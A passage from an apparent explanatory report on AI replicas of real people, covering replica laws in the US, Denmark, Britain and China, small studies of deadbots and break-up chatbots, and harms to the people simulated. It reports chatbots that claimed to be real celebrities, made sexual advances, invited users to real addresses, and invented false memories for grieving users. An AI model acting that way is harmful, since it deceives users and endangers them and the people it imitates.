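These limits would prevent some of the open-ended permissions that worry ethicists, but they wouldn't give people a right to change their minds. If Amy signed a ten-year licence and regretted it after a month, she could withdraw only if the contract allowed it. Replicas made under a licence could also stay in use, on the same terms, after the licence expires. That makes sense for a finished film, but a voice bot produces new sentences every time someone talks to it, and the bill doesn't make clear whether those would count as continued use of an old replica.

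After a death, the right would pass to the heirs for ten years. They could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they showed that the voice or likeness had recently been in authorised public use, such as in songs still on sale. If a family had only a mother's voicemails, her protection would normally end after ten years, because the voicemails wouldn't be in public use. The rules would also cover people who died before the bill became law, but they wouldn't have helped Jessica Pereira's family, because her fiancé's simulation of her was a text chatbot.

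### Takedowns and free speech

Most disputes under the bill would probably start with a complaint to a platform. The complainant would identify the replica and sign a statement that they believe in good faith it is unauthorised and no exception applies. To avoid liability, the platform would then have to remove the replica as soon as feasible. Sites built around users' uploads would also have to remove later copies of the same file, which they would recognise by a digital fingerprint. A new clip made with the same cloned voice would have a different fingerprint, so Amy would have to complain again.

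The 2026 version added a counter-notice that uploaders can send to object. It must have a physical signature witnessed by a notary, though the person complaining can sign electronically. Under the U.S. Senate text, the platform can choose to restore the material after at least 14 days, unless someone has sued. Donaldson's summary leaves out that choice and says the material is restored if nobody sues.

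The bill makes exceptions for genuine news, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. It also allows replicas in documentaries and biographical works, including partly fictional ones, provided they don't give the false impression that the person took part. None of these exceptions applies to sexually explicit material.

Senator Ted Cruz thought this was not enough. On 30 September 2026 Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Cruz blocked it. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, reports that he was concerned the bill might apply to satire from sites like *The Onion* or the AI images that President Trump shares. Cruz had voted for the bill in committee. Blackburn replied that the bill posed no threat to free speech, and her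 co-sponsor Chris Coons said that it had already been through hearings, technical review and amendment.

The exception for satire answers Cruz on paper, but a platform's staff would have to decide quickly whether a clip was satire. They would have a strong incentive to remove it, because a platform loses almost nothing by taking down a lawful joke and could owe $25,000 or more for leaving up an unlawful clip. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made similar criticisms of the 2025 version. Supporters can point to the new counter-notice and to a penalty of at least $25,000 for knowingly making a false complaint, which includes failing to consider the exceptions in good faith. Those are real safeguards, but a comedian might still decide not to contest the removal of one joke if it meant visiting a notary and waiting two weeks.

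This argument is mostly about public figures. A fake voice message from someone's former partner is rarely political speech, so a law limited to private people would have been easier to defend. However, it would have lost much of its support from the entertainment industry.

Cruz said he was willing to work with Blackburn on the text. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it a fifth time. If it passes, Tennessee's law and other state laws that existed on 2 January 2025 would stay in force. States could also regulate text-only replicas, because the bill overrides only claims about voices and visual likenesses.

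### Denmark and the United Kingdom

In 2025 the Danish government proposed using copyright law to protect everyone's face, body and voice against realistic digital imitations. Under the draft it published for consultation that summer, nobody could make such an imitation available to the public without the person's consent, and the protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. The draft made exceptions for satire, parody and social criticism, unless they amounted to seriously harmful disinformation. Ministers originally planned for the law to take effect on 31 March 2026.

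News coverage often described the draft as giving people copyright in themselves, which makes it sound broader than it was. It protected physical characteristics, so it wouldn't have covered Amy's way of texting. It also dealt with publication, so it wouldn't have covered a clone that only Ben heard.

Britain has no general right of this kind. Rihanna won a case against Topshop, which sold T-shirts with her photograph on them in 2012, because buyers were likely to think that she had approved them. This claim, known as passing off, depends on a reputation that customers recognise, and Amy doesn't have one. In December 2024 the British government consulted on whether people needed stronger protection against digital replicas. In its March 2026 report on copyright and AI, it promised to consult further on the question but created no new right.

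Since February 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to create a sexually explicit deepfake of an adult without their consent, even if the maker never shows it to anyone. This goes further than American federal law, which punishes people who publish such images. The English offence is unusual among laws on replicas because it clearly applies to what someone makes in private, but it covers only images.

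### Two rulings from Beijing

China already protects ordinary people's faces and voices more broadly. Its Civil Code forbids making, using or publishing another person's likeness without consent, even if not for profit, and applies the same rules to voices as far as they fit. An exception for personal study and art appreciation covers only likenesses that are already public. If Ben lived in China and cloned Amy's voice from her private messages, he might infringe her rights just by making the clone.

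In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court applied these rules to a cloned voice. Yin, a voice actor, had recorded audiobooks for a media company. The company passed her recordings to a software firm, which used them to create a synthetic voice, and she later found other works narrated in that voice. The court held that Yin's rights extended to an AI voice if people could recognise it as hers from its tone, intonation and style of pronunciation. The media company owned the copyright in the recordings, but this did not entitle it to let others clone her voice. The court ordered the media company and the software firm to pay her 250,000 yuan (about $35,000).

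This is useful for anyone whose recordings are held by someone else. If owning the copyright in a recording doesn't include permission to clone the speaker, receiving a voice message shouldn't either.

An earlier case from the same court is closer to an ex-partner bot. A bookkeeping app let users create AI companions and choose each one's name, picture and relationship to them, such as boyfriend or mother. Many users chose a celebrity whom the court identified only as He. They uploaded pictures of him and "trained" the character by supplying things for it to say, and the company's software then offered the character to other users.

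The company argued that its users had done all this and that it had only provided the technology. The court disagreed, because the company had designed the rules and algorithms that organised the users' contributions. It held that the company had infringed He's rights to his name and likeness, and his general right to personal freedom and dignity, by turning him into a virtual character without his agreement. China's Supreme People's Court publicised the decision in April 2022 as a model case.

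The finding about dignity is the best precedent in any of these countries for protecting a personality as well as a face or voice. But the man in that case was famous, the character used his name and picture, and many people could talk to it, so a court might decide differently about a nameless text bot with one user.

### China's rules for companion services and virtual humans

The Chinese rules on human-like AI that took effect on 15 July 2026 do cover text. They apply to services that simulate a person's personality traits, ways of thinking and style of communication to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. This description fits an ex-partner bot or deadbot much better than anything in the American bill. But the rules exclude work assistants and probably don't apply to systems that a company uses only internally, so an employer's replica of a departed colleague would usually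 fall outside them. It is unclear whether they apply to ex.skill, whose developer publishes a set of instructions and doesn't run a service.

China's rules on AI companions mainly protect the user. Latham & Watkins' article-by-article summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), lists no duty to ask the person simulated for consent. Providers must tell users that they are talking to an AI, avoid encouraging dependence, let people leave easily and give notice before closing a service. They may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, which would seem to rule out a deadbot of a mother for her eight-year-old son, even if she had agreed to it before she died.

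Even the data rules focus on the user. A provider needs separate consent before it trains a model on sensitive information from a conversation, and Latham & Watkins takes this to mean the user's consent. If Ben typed in what Amy had told him about her health, his consent could satisfy this rule, although China's general privacy law might still require hers. Providers also must not generate content that infringes other people's rights. Amy could rely on that, but she would have to show that the bot infringed her rights under some other law, such as the Civil Code. Fines reach only 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) in serious cases, or 200,000 yuan where a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm.

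A separate Chinese draft from April 2026, on "digital virtual humans", would require the consent of the person simulated. *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* (Tang, 2026) explains that the draft defines a digital human as a virtual figure that simulates human appearance and also has features such as a voice, behaviour and personality. This excludes text bots, which have no appearance, and seems to exclude voice clones without a face.

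Under the draft, anyone who uses a person's sensitive information to build a virtual human would need that person's separate consent, according to a report on the Chinese news site Huanqiu. Separate consent means agreement to this specific use, not a general acceptance of terms. The draft also covers what must happen when the person withdraws consent, and China's privacy law already requires organisations to delete the person's information in that case. Yu Xun, a law professor quoted in the report, said that any ordinary user can now create and publish a virtual human, so the rules need to set out users' duties as well as companies'.

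The draft is not yet law. The consultation closed on 6 May 2026, and in early July Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) still listed the responses as being processed. No final version seems to have appeared since. Even if the regulator adopts the draft unchanged, its rules, which would require the ex's consent, would not cover a text-only ex-partner service. Such a service would be subject to the July rules, which don't require that consent.

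### How the laws compare

| Law or proposal | Text only | Voice | Face | Private use | After death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state publicity rights | Sometimes, in commerce | Usually, in commerce | Yes, in commerce | Generally not covered | Varies from nothing to 100 years |
| NO FAKES Act (not passed) | No | Yes, if highly realistic | Yes, if highly realistic | Not covered | 10 years, renewable up to 70 |
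| Danish draft of 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Not covered | 50 years |
| Chinese Civil Code | Possibly, as a matter of dignity | Yes | Yes | Possibly covered | Close relatives can sue |
| Chinese rules on human-like services | Yes, but no duty to ask the person simulated | Same as text | Same as text | Covered if the user relies on a public service | No special rule on consent |
| Chinese draft on virtual humans | No | Only with a human appearance | Yes, with separate consent | Aimed at services | Civil Code applies |

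Lawmakers have some good reasons to leave text out of these laws. People can usually recognise a voice or face at once, but even friends have trouble recognising someone from a few minutes of text chat. A right over one's writing style could also threaten parodies, pastiches and novels, and two people with similar habits might both claim the same style. Kozinski's objection to the robot case would be even stronger if anyone could sue over a text that reminded readers of them.

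A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. It could forbid publishing a chatbot under a private person's real name, or with details that identify them, without their consent. Because the name or details would identify the person, a court wouldn't have to decide who owns a writing habit. Parodies of politicians would be unaffected.

Such a rule still wouldn't apply to a bot that Ben keeps to himself. The English offence of making sexual deepfakes shows that lawmakers will sometimes regulate private conduct if they think the material is degrading enough. A chatbot that plays out sexual scenes as Amy could be just as degrading as a fake photograph of her, but the offence doesn't cover it because the bot produces only words.

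## What replicas do to the people who use them

Under China's rules for companion services, providers must not encourage dependence, and some therapists fear that replicas will keep people stuck in their grief. Research on these effects is recent, and the studies are small. The three main studies of deadbots together include 47 people who talked to a simulation of someone they had lost. All three rely on interviews, and none measured grief before and after people used the deadbot. Nobody seems to have published a study of people who use ex-partner bots.

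### Continuing bonds and prolonged grief

Mourners keep up bonds with the dead in many ways, such as holding on to old clothes, talking to a photograph or imagining what the person would say about a new job. Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman proposed the theory of continuing bonds in a 1996 book. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) lists several benefits, including a chance to say goodbye, settle unfinished business or look for practical guidance. It adds that mourners often hide these habits because they fear friends will think them unwell.

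Doctors can diagnose prolonged grief disorder when intense grief lasts at least six months, under the World Health Organization's manual, or twelve months, under the American psychiatric manual. Symptoms include constant yearning, numbness and a sense that life has lost its meaning. They must also cause serious distress or make it hard to function, beyond what is expected in the person's culture. *The "Conversation" about Loss* (Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 10 percent of bereaved people develop the disorder.

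The dual-process model, a widely used theory of grief, helps explain how a deadbot could benefit or harm a mourner. In this model, mourners both face their loss, by remembering and yearning, and rebuild their lives, by learning new skills and making new plans. Healthy grieving moves back and forth between the two, and people who get stuck on one side are at greater risk of prolonged grief.

Talking to a deadbot is mostly a way of facing the loss. This might help a man who has kept himself busy with paperwork since his wife's funeral and hasn't let himself miss her. But a man who spends every evening looking at photographs of his wife already dwells on the loss too much, and this might make him dwell on it more. A deadbot could also help either man avoid the loss, if he starts to feel as though his wife is still available. The theory therefore can't settle whether deadbots are good for people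 in general. It suggests that the effect depends on what else a mourner is doing and what the conversations replace.

### Whom the researchers asked

Xygkou and colleagues found ten mourners, nine of them men, through Facebook, Reddit and chatbot forums, and interviewed each for about an hour. Five had talked to a simulation of the person they had lost, and the other five used Replika, a companion app, as a friend or romantic partner. Three of the five simulations ran on Project December, the website that Joshua Barbeau used. One participant, a software engineer, had trained his own bot on real conversations with his father.

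Li and Lan (2026), in *Remember You*, interviewed 26 users in China, aged 17 to 40, who had talked to a deadbot for at least a month. Half had used one for more than six months, and two people had used one for two years. Most had lost a parent or grandparent, and one had lost a boyfriend. Seventeen of the 26 set up Doubao, a general chatbot from ByteDance, to play the dead person instead of using a specialist service.

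The third study is the only one in which researchers provided the deadbots. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026), Manning, Sullivan and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder had 16 bereaved volunteers talk to two bots in random order, for about 20 minutes each. One bot spoke as the dead person ("I love tulips"), and the other spoke about them, like a family archivist ("her favourite flower was the tulip"). Both ran on GPT-4, and a researcher copied messages back and forth, checked each reply and lightly edited some of them. Replies took 60 to 90 seconds.

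All three teams reported mostly positive reactions, as one would expect from the people they recruited. Xygkou and colleagues looked for mourners who were already using chatbots, and acknowledged that this may be why they found nobody who had failed to connect with one. Li and Lan recruited on social media platforms where people discuss digital mourning. Manning and colleagues accepted only people willing to talk to an AI version of someone they had lost. Anyone who tried a deadbot once, hated it and deleted it would probably not appear in the first two studies.

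The studies also provide little evidence about replicas made from message archives. The Boulder bots used a short description of the person's character and way of talking. Li and Lan's users typed in memories and favourite phrases, and a few added voice recordings. The engineer's bot is the clearest case of a replica trained on someone's real messages.

### Comfort and unfinished business

The most consistent benefit was a chance to say something that had gone unsaid. One man in Xygkou and colleagues' study had never been close to his father, and used Project December to have the conversation they might have had if his father had been more open. He called it "strangely therapeutic", though he knew it was a simulation. A woman in Li and Lan's study felt guilty because she had thought death might be a relief when her grandmother was suffering. She called an AI replica of her grandmother and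 felt forgiven. She knew it wasn't real but said it made her feel better.

In Boulder, a woman whose grandmother had once promised to visit her after death thanked the bot for keeping the promise. Another volunteer said she was getting "the closure I needed so bad". The paper identifies the person this second volunteer lost as her grandmother in a table, her mother in one passage and her sister in another, so the details of her case are not very reliable.

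Users also valued having something to talk to when nobody else was around or willing. One of the Project December users found the bot most useful late at night, when she was alone, though she said that talking to her friends and family was more effective. When a Chinese user told a friend about her grandfather's death, the friend replied that what's done is done. Another compared her deadbot to a crutch. Many worried about wearing out their friends by returning to the same subject.

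The software engineer saw his bot as a way to introduce his daughter to her grandfather, whom she had never met. On special days he let her talk to the simulation, and she then came to him with questions it couldn't answer. This seems a good way to use a replica, partly because someone who knew the grandfather was there to correct it. A child who used the bot alone couldn't tell which of the opinions it expressed were really her grandfather's.

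### Sounding right mattered more than being right

The Boulder team expected it to matter a lot whether a bot spoke as the dead person or about them. Volunteers mostly preferred the bot that spoke as the person because it felt more immediate, but they often ignored the distinction. Several addressed the archivist, the bot that spoke about the person, as "grandma" or "grandpa" right after it had explained that it was speaking about their grandparent. Designing a bot to speak about the dead person may therefore protect users less than its designers hope.

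According to Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Chat With an A.I. 'Ghost' of a Deceased Loved One?* (2026), the bots sometimes made up facts about the person they imitated, but this hardly affected people's experience. Small word choices had a larger effect. One man's bot got his stepfather's background right but opened with a greeting his stepfather would never have used, and the man couldn't get back into the conversation. A woman accepted "mija", a Spanish endearment her grandmother did use, but winced at the bot's other endearments.

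One volunteer recognised her grandmother in the archivist but took no comfort from the likeness. The archivist seemed more like her grandmother than the bot that played her grandmother did, because her grandmother used to talk at people instead of with them. The researchers hadn't known this, so the resemblance was accidental.

In an earlier study by Xygkou and colleagues, mourners sometimes attributed a bot's mistakes to the dead person's own failings. A man in Li and Lan's study likewise put his AI uncle's forgetfulness down to his uncle's age. This helps explain how someone can find a replica convincing even when it reproduces the person poorly.

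This also matters for consent, because if a paragraph of description can move people this much, it is harder to argue that comforting a mourner requires a mother's entire chat history, including what her friends told her in confidence. Nobody has directly compared replicas built from a description with replicas built from a chat history, and the effect of a short description might wear off after a few conversations.

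### Memories that may not be memories

Li and Lan focused mainly on how deadbots affect memory. Some users said their memories had become stronger. One had struggled on her own to remember times with her grandmother, and felt that chatting with the bot had deepened the memories they shared. This is plausible, since people remember better what they go over repeatedly. But the bot can only go over what the user has told it or details it invents.

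The users had carefully chosen what material went into their deadbots. One kept family secrets out of her AI grandmother, quoting an old saying that family shame should not spread. Another was gradually forgetting her father's stern and stubborn side because she didn't want the bot to become like that. Leaving out the painful parts protects the dead person's privacy, but it also makes the replica nicer than the real person was. Mourners often idealise the dead without a deadbot, and the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how much the deadbots added.

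Invented memories are more worrying. A user showed her AI grandmother an old photograph. The bot replied that the day had been very windy, and that when her grandmother told her to wear her scarf, she had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. The user couldn't remember this, and wondered whether she had forgotten it or the bot had made it up.

A false story about a scarf does little damage, and she at least asked the question. The same process could give someone a false memory of an apology, or of an argument in which a sibling behaved badly. Li and Lan cite experiments in which AI-edited pictures and videos gave people false memories, but they did not test their own users for them. With a deadbot, a living relative might be able to say whether a day was windy, but few users are likely to ask because many keep the bot private.

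### Dependence and long-term effects

When users talked about dependence, they mostly described what might happen later, or to someone else. One Boulder volunteer worried about her brother, who was still asking, months after a death, how the person could have done this to him. She thought he could get addicted to looking for an explanation, and that no answer would be enough. Another volunteer imagined using the bot for months and wasn't sure he would like the person he became. These are sensible worries, but the volunteers couldn't tell after 40 minutes with a deadbot whether they would come true.

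Li and Lan's longer-term users were also wary. A young man who simulated a friend feared investing his feelings in the bot and then being hurt again when he noticed that it was only an AI. Users often stepped back when the bot forgot something or said something illogical, which reminded them that it was an AI. Better models will make fewer such mistakes, so users may be reminded less often. A service could add deliberate reminders, but the Boulder volunteers tended to ignore the archivist's introduction, which suggests that a label may have little effect.

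The best evidence against lasting dependence is that many people stop. Xygkou told Undark (2024) that most of her ten participants had talked to their chatbots for less than a year, as a way through the most intense stage of grief. The three Project December users had spent only about 3 to 11 hours in total with their simulations. But Project December's bots expired, at least in its early days, which may have partly limited their use. The engineer who had built his own bot, which didn't expire, was still using it occasionally after five years.

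There seems to have been no controlled trial of a deadbot, and no study that followed users over several years. Even the people who had used one for two or five years spoke to researchers only once. Hatherley and colleagues, who are hopeful about deadbots in therapy, accept that the evidence can't yet show whether deadbots are safe or effective. They suggest using one in the "empty chair" exercise, in which a patient speaks to an imagined person sitting opposite. They also suggest making the bot as art therapy, like drawing the dead person or making a scrapbook.

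A trial could test either idea. Therapists could randomly assign patients to the ordinary exercise or to one with a deadbot, then compare their grief and daily functioning a year later. This would show whether the deadbot adds anything to the existing exercise, but not what happens when someone uses one alone late at night, which seems closer to how most people use them.

Even less is known about losing a replica. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) discusses how to design psychologically safe endings for relationships with chatbots in general. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, the researcher Jaime Banks surveyed its users and found that their reactions ranged from indifference to mourning. Those companions were invented characters. Losing a simulation of one's mother could be worse, because it repeats an earlier loss, or easier, because the user has already accepted that she is dead.

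Xygkou and colleagues recorded what a malfunction was like for a mourner. A man who had been using Replika as a friend when his stepfather died found that it began to give strange answers and act as if it were angry with him. He was trying to talk about his feelings and ended up dealing with technical problems. Researchers could have learned more from the closures of Chinese companion services in July 2026. ByteDance was among the companies involved, and most of the users Li and Lan interviewed had made their deadbots with a ByteDance product. If any of them lost a deadbot, interviewing them again could show what happened next.

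### A break-up chatbot that doesn't imitate the ex

The evidence on ex-partner bots consists of journalists' tests and users' posts, such as those about ex.skill. Findings about deadbots may not apply to them, because an ex can still reply, find someone new or come back.

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, May 2026), a controlled study that at first looks relevant, tested the researchers' own chatbot, *overit*, on 254 adults in the United States and Britain who had been through a break-up. The researchers randomly assigned 121 people to have one conversation of about 20 minutes with the chatbot and 133 to fill in surveys only. Everyone answered a 16-item questionnaire about distress over the break-up at the start and again a week later.

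*Overit* talks with users about an ex without pretending to be that person, and the ex's first name is almost all the information it has about them. It asks what happened and looks for a painful belief in the user's answers, such as "I was abandoned because I am not enough". It then asks the user to weigh the evidence for that belief and consider other explanations, and finally asks what has changed in their thinking. Language models tend to agree with users, which is unhelpful when the user believes something false and cruel about themselves. The designers therefore used a second call to the model to check whether the conversation had identified and challenged such a belief.

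Among those who completed the one-week survey, distress fell by an average of 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the other group, a fairly large difference for one short conversation. After about a month, the falls were 9.8 and 7.3 points, so the gap had narrowed from 5.5 points to 2.5. The chatbot may have helped people recover sooner without changing how much they eventually recovered.

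The trial has clear weaknesses. A third of the participants dropped out before the one-week survey. The average break-up was nearly 18 months old, so the results are weak evidence about the painful first weeks. The chatbot group also saw their own distress score, which may have affected later answers. Most importantly, the comparison group didn't talk to anything. Menzel and colleagues accept that the benefit could have come from reflecting on the break-up, from expecting to feel better or from any sympathetic conversation.

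None of the benefit can be credited to replicas, because nobody in the trial used one. If *overit* works as its designers think, by prompting users to question their own assumptions, an ex-partner bot would probably do nearly the opposite, because it gives users an answer in the ex's voice. Someone who believes they weren't good enough might hear the replica agree, or say that they were wonderful and that leaving was a mistake.

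Any conversation about a break-up might help, including one with a replica. To find out, researchers would need to compare *overit*, an ordinary friendly chatbot and an ex-partner bot. They would also need many ex-partners to consent, or a good reason to proceed without their consent.

Two other results from the trial are relevant to ex-partner bots. First, people who had no chatbot improved by 7.3 points in about a month. Somebody who makes a replica of an ex and feels better a month later may sincerely credit the replica for an improvement that would have happened anyway. Second, 42 percent of the participants were still in contact with their former partner. People like them could easily take something a replica said into their next conversation with the real person.

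### Confronting a synthetic perpetrator

The only published before-and-after scores for people who talked to a simulation of a specific living person seem to come from therapy for victims of sexual violence. Van Minnen and colleagues treated two women, called Jill and Meg in the paper. Each had one 90-minute video call with a deepfake of a man who had abused her. Both had already had eight days of intensive trauma treatment. Six months afterwards, Jill still blamed herself for telling nobody, and Meg had relapsed.

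The likeness was crude. The head hardly moved and the voice was the therapist's own, but both women said it felt real. Van Minnen said in Voxweb's *Professor lets victims talk to a deepfake to process their trauma* (2023) that the patients were fairly relaxed while they saw only the still photograph, but froze as soon as it moved. Jill trembled at first and ended by telling the man he was weak. Meg told him she hoped he would drop dead and slammed the laptop shut.

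The women rated their power relative to the perpetrator just before and just after the call. The other scores come from a week before and a week after.

| Measure | Jill before | Jill after | Meg before | Meg after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-blame (lower is better) | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Self-forgiveness (higher is better) | 23 | 29 | 23 | 32 |
| PTSD symptoms (above 33 suggests PTSD) | 11 | 4 | 47 | 16 |
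| Power relative to the perpetrator (higher is better) | 59 | 95 | 52 | 94 |

Meg's fall from 47 to 16 is striking, but two patients without a comparison group can't establish that a treatment works, and nobody knows whether the improvement lasted. The therapist told both women repeatedly that the abuse was not their fault, and hearing this might have helped them even without the moving face. Both thought the face made the difference, because they had already tried speaking to the perpetrator in their imagination.

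Two of the researchers had founded the company that supplied the technology. The original paper declared no commercial or financial interests, and *Corrigendum* (van Minnen, ter Heide and colleagues, 2023) corrected it.

A better study is under way. *Deepfake perpetrator conversation for adults with sexual abuse-related posttraumatic stress disorder*, by Ter Heide, Bicanic and colleagues, describes a trial with ten patients but reports no results yet. Each patient answers daily questions for a randomly chosen 10, 15 or 20 days before the session, and continues afterwards. If patients improve soon after the session whichever day it falls on, the session is a more likely cause than the passing of time. The trial is still small, though, and has no group that gets a different treatment.

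In the first study, the simulated perpetrator always expressed remorse. In the new trial, it will not apologise if the real perpetrator would have been unlikely to, according to the trial's entry on Onderzoek met Mensen, a Dutch register of medical research. The trial also excludes anyone who can't fully understand that they are talking to a therapist. Patients have a preparatory session and a debriefing, and a second therapist sits beside them during the call.

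Van Minnen suggested to Voxweb that the technique could also help people confront a bully or an ex who treated them badly. Critics asked whether a patient might become less careful around a dangerous man. Van Minnen thought this risk small, because patients know they talked to a deepfake. Jill went back to the shop where the man had abused her and was no longer afraid. Losing her fear was a recovery for her, but it would have been a bad result if he had still been violent.

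### What separates good outcomes from bad ones

The studies contain very few bad outcomes, so any account of what causes them is partly guesswork. The people who spoke most warmly of a replica tended to have something particular to say to it, such as a goodbye or a confession. They usually remembered that it was a simulation, and many also had friends, relatives or a therapist. Li and Lan similarly thought deadbots were most likely to help people who keep some emotional distance and use them as a supplement. They were more concerned about people who find it hard to stop or who use the bot to avoid facing the loss.

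These patterns may not be causal. Someone with close friends and a clear purpose would probably grieve more easily with or without a deadbot. A person in severe grief may talk to a deadbot all day because they are unwell, in which case taking it away might not help. Only a study that followed people from the start could separate these explanations.

Knowing that a replica is a fiction may also protect people less than it seems to. Hatherley and colleagues collected press accounts of users who knew what they were talking to and still felt that the person was there. Rebecca Nolan, who built a bot of her dead father, was wary of the idea throughout. But her mother was dying at the time, and part of Nolan hoped that if the bot succeeded, she wouldn't have to lose her mother as well. She said that a grieving person can easily believe a tool's illogical promises.

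The strongest claims about the benefits and harms of replicas still rest on individual stories or on no cases at all. Nora Lindemann, an ethicist quoted by Smithsonian magazine, fears that users of deadbots won't need to adjust to a world without the dead person. No study has shown this happening, and none has lasted long enough to rule it out. Studies also haven't shown that a deadbot shortens grief, or that losing one amounts to a second bereavement. The evidence that ex-partner bots help people move on is as weak as the evidence that they keep people attached.

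## What happens to the people simulated

Most of the documented harm to the people simulated comes from replicas that strangers could find and use, such as a chatbot that gave out a woman's home address. No former partner seems to have publicly described discovering a private bot of themselves, so claims about that experience are still predictions, though some are plausible.

People also disagree about when a harm has occurred. The OECD's incident monitor classed ex.skill as a hazard because no harm had come to light. But in *Meta's AI Chatbots Impersonate Celebrities and Generate Sexualized Content Without Consent* (2025), it classed Meta's bots as an incident with realised harm, because using people's likenesses without permission breaches their rights. By that standard, an ex-partner bot could be an incident as soon as someone makes it. This section begins with consequences that someone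 felt or acted on and leaves bots made in secret until last.

### Harassment and exposed facts

James Florence, an IT worker from Plymouth, Massachusetts, harassed women he knew for 16 years, mostly with fake accounts and doctored pictures. Towards the end he also used chatbots. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), which he agreed to as part of his guilty plea, he made at least three bots of one woman between about September 2023 and July 2024. If a stranger asked where the woman, a professor, lived, a bot could give her real address and invite the stranger over. 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform* lists other facts the bots had about her, including her date of birth, where her husband and a close friend worked, and the date her mother died.

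Strangers threatened her. Some said they would show images of her to her colleagues or students unless she met their demands, which included making sexual pictures. She had already deleted her Twitter account because of Florence, and by August 2024 she had received dozens of distressing messages and calls. The court record links the threats to pictures and contact details that Florence had posted elsewhere, so it's hard to say how much the bots contributed. But they did give strangers another way to get her address, and they falsely suggested that she wanted visitors.

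Florence pleaded guilty in April 2025 to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child pornography. None of the charges was specific to chatbots. In July a federal judge sentenced him to nine years in prison, followed by ten years of supervised release. The prosecutor had asked for nine years and the defence for 57 months, the Plymouth Independent reported. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced the sentence in *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced*, many of the women were still hearing from strangers who had come across what he published.

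Another of his victims had known him for almost 20 years and considered him a close friend for much of that time. After she learned of fake accounts in her name, she was nervous even about going to the grocery store, in case somebody there believed they had talked to her online. Her fear was about accounts rather than chatbots, but a public replica gives the person simulated the same reason to worry, and it can hold far more conversations than one stalker could.

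These bots could do harm without being good likenesses. The address had to be right, but the professor's sense of humour didn't, and simulating Florence didn't require years of her messages. This kind of harm therefore depends little on technical progress in imitating people more accurately, and it was already possible with the chatbots of 2023.

Other women may be exposed in a similar way. *Dad Discovers Murdered Daughter Is Now a Chatbot* (Dier, 2024) quotes a finding by the magazine WIRED that users of Character.AI, a site for making and sharing chatbots, had created personas of real people without their consent, including women who already faced harassment online. A woman in that position has good reason to fear that her harassers made the bot, though the finding doesn't show that they did.

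### False words that other people believe

In January 2024 a recording spread online in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of a high school near Baltimore, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The recording used a clone of his voice. The school district put him on leave, strangers threatened him, and police officers guarded his house. In April the police charged the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, with faking the recording. Eiswert had been looking into a suspicious payment that Darien had authorised. A year later Darien took a plea deal in which he did not admit guilt but conceded that prosecutors had enough evidence to convict him. He received four months in jail.

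The fake of the principal was a single clip that nobody could talk to, yet the police still took about three months to announce that he hadn't said those things. Until then, a denial from him proved little, because he would also have denied it if the clip had been real.

Chatbots can also attribute words to real people who never said them, on a much larger scale. In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* described dozens of bots of stars, including Scarlett Johansson and Anne Hathaway, on Meta's platforms. Users made many of them with a Meta tool, but a Meta employee made at least three, including two of Swift. That employee's chatbots, some of which were invented characters, recorded more than 10 million interactions. In several weeks of tests, the celebrity bots often insisted they were the real people and routinely made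 sexual advances. The Swift bots invited a tester to the singer's home in Nashville. Some bots produced intimate, lifelike pictures of the stars. Meta also let users publish bots of child actors.

The report has much better evidence of what the bots did than of how the stars felt about it. Hathaway's spokesman said she knew about intimate images made with AI and was considering her response. Representatives of the others declined to comment or didn't reply. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, warned that an obsessive fan could become attached to a bot that claims to be a real star, but Reuters didn't report that anyone had gone to Swift's home.

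The worry is reasonable, though, because some users evidently accept chatbots' invitations to meet. Reuters had reported the same month that a 76-year-old man with cognitive problems fell and died on his way to meet a Meta chatbot, which had invited him to New York. The bot was a variant of a persona Meta had developed with the celebrity Kendall Jenner. If the address a bot gives belongs to a real person, that person has to deal with whoever arrives.

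Permission doesn't prevent every problem of this kind. The influencer Caryn Marjorie had lent her name and personality to a chatbot called CarynAI, and some users described very dark fantasies to it. In The Conversation's *An influencer's AI clone started offering fans 'mind-blowing sexual experiences'*, she says the bot disturbed her more than the users did, because it played along. She felt she no longer controlled her persona, but she at least had the power to end that version, and did so in early 2024.

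With an ex-partner bot, false quotes would more likely spread through screenshots. Olteanu and colleagues distinguish people who talk to a simulation from spectators who only see its output, and most people who encountered the ex.skill trend were spectators. A user who posts that their ex "admitted" to never loving them may mean it as a joke or a confession about the software, but mutual friends who recognise the couple could believe the ex really said it. It seems very likely that this has happened, but there is no documented case.

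### Finding a replica of a murdered daughter

In October 2024, Drew Crecente learned from a Google alert that his daughter Jennifer had a new profile online. Her ex-boyfriend had murdered her in 2006, when she was 18. According to The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024), the profile was on Character.AI and had her full name, her yearbook photograph and a button inviting people to chat. "My pulse was racing," said Crecente, who wanted a way to make the chatbot stop.

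The biography called her an expert on video games and technology. Her father thought this didn't describe her and that software might have confused her with her uncle Brian, who founded a games news site. He never talked to the bot. He said the mistakes didn't matter, because it was distressing enough that a company might be making money from his murdered daughter's name. Users of deadbots have sometimes lost interest over one wrong greeting, but a perfectly accurate bot would probably have upset Crecente at least as much.

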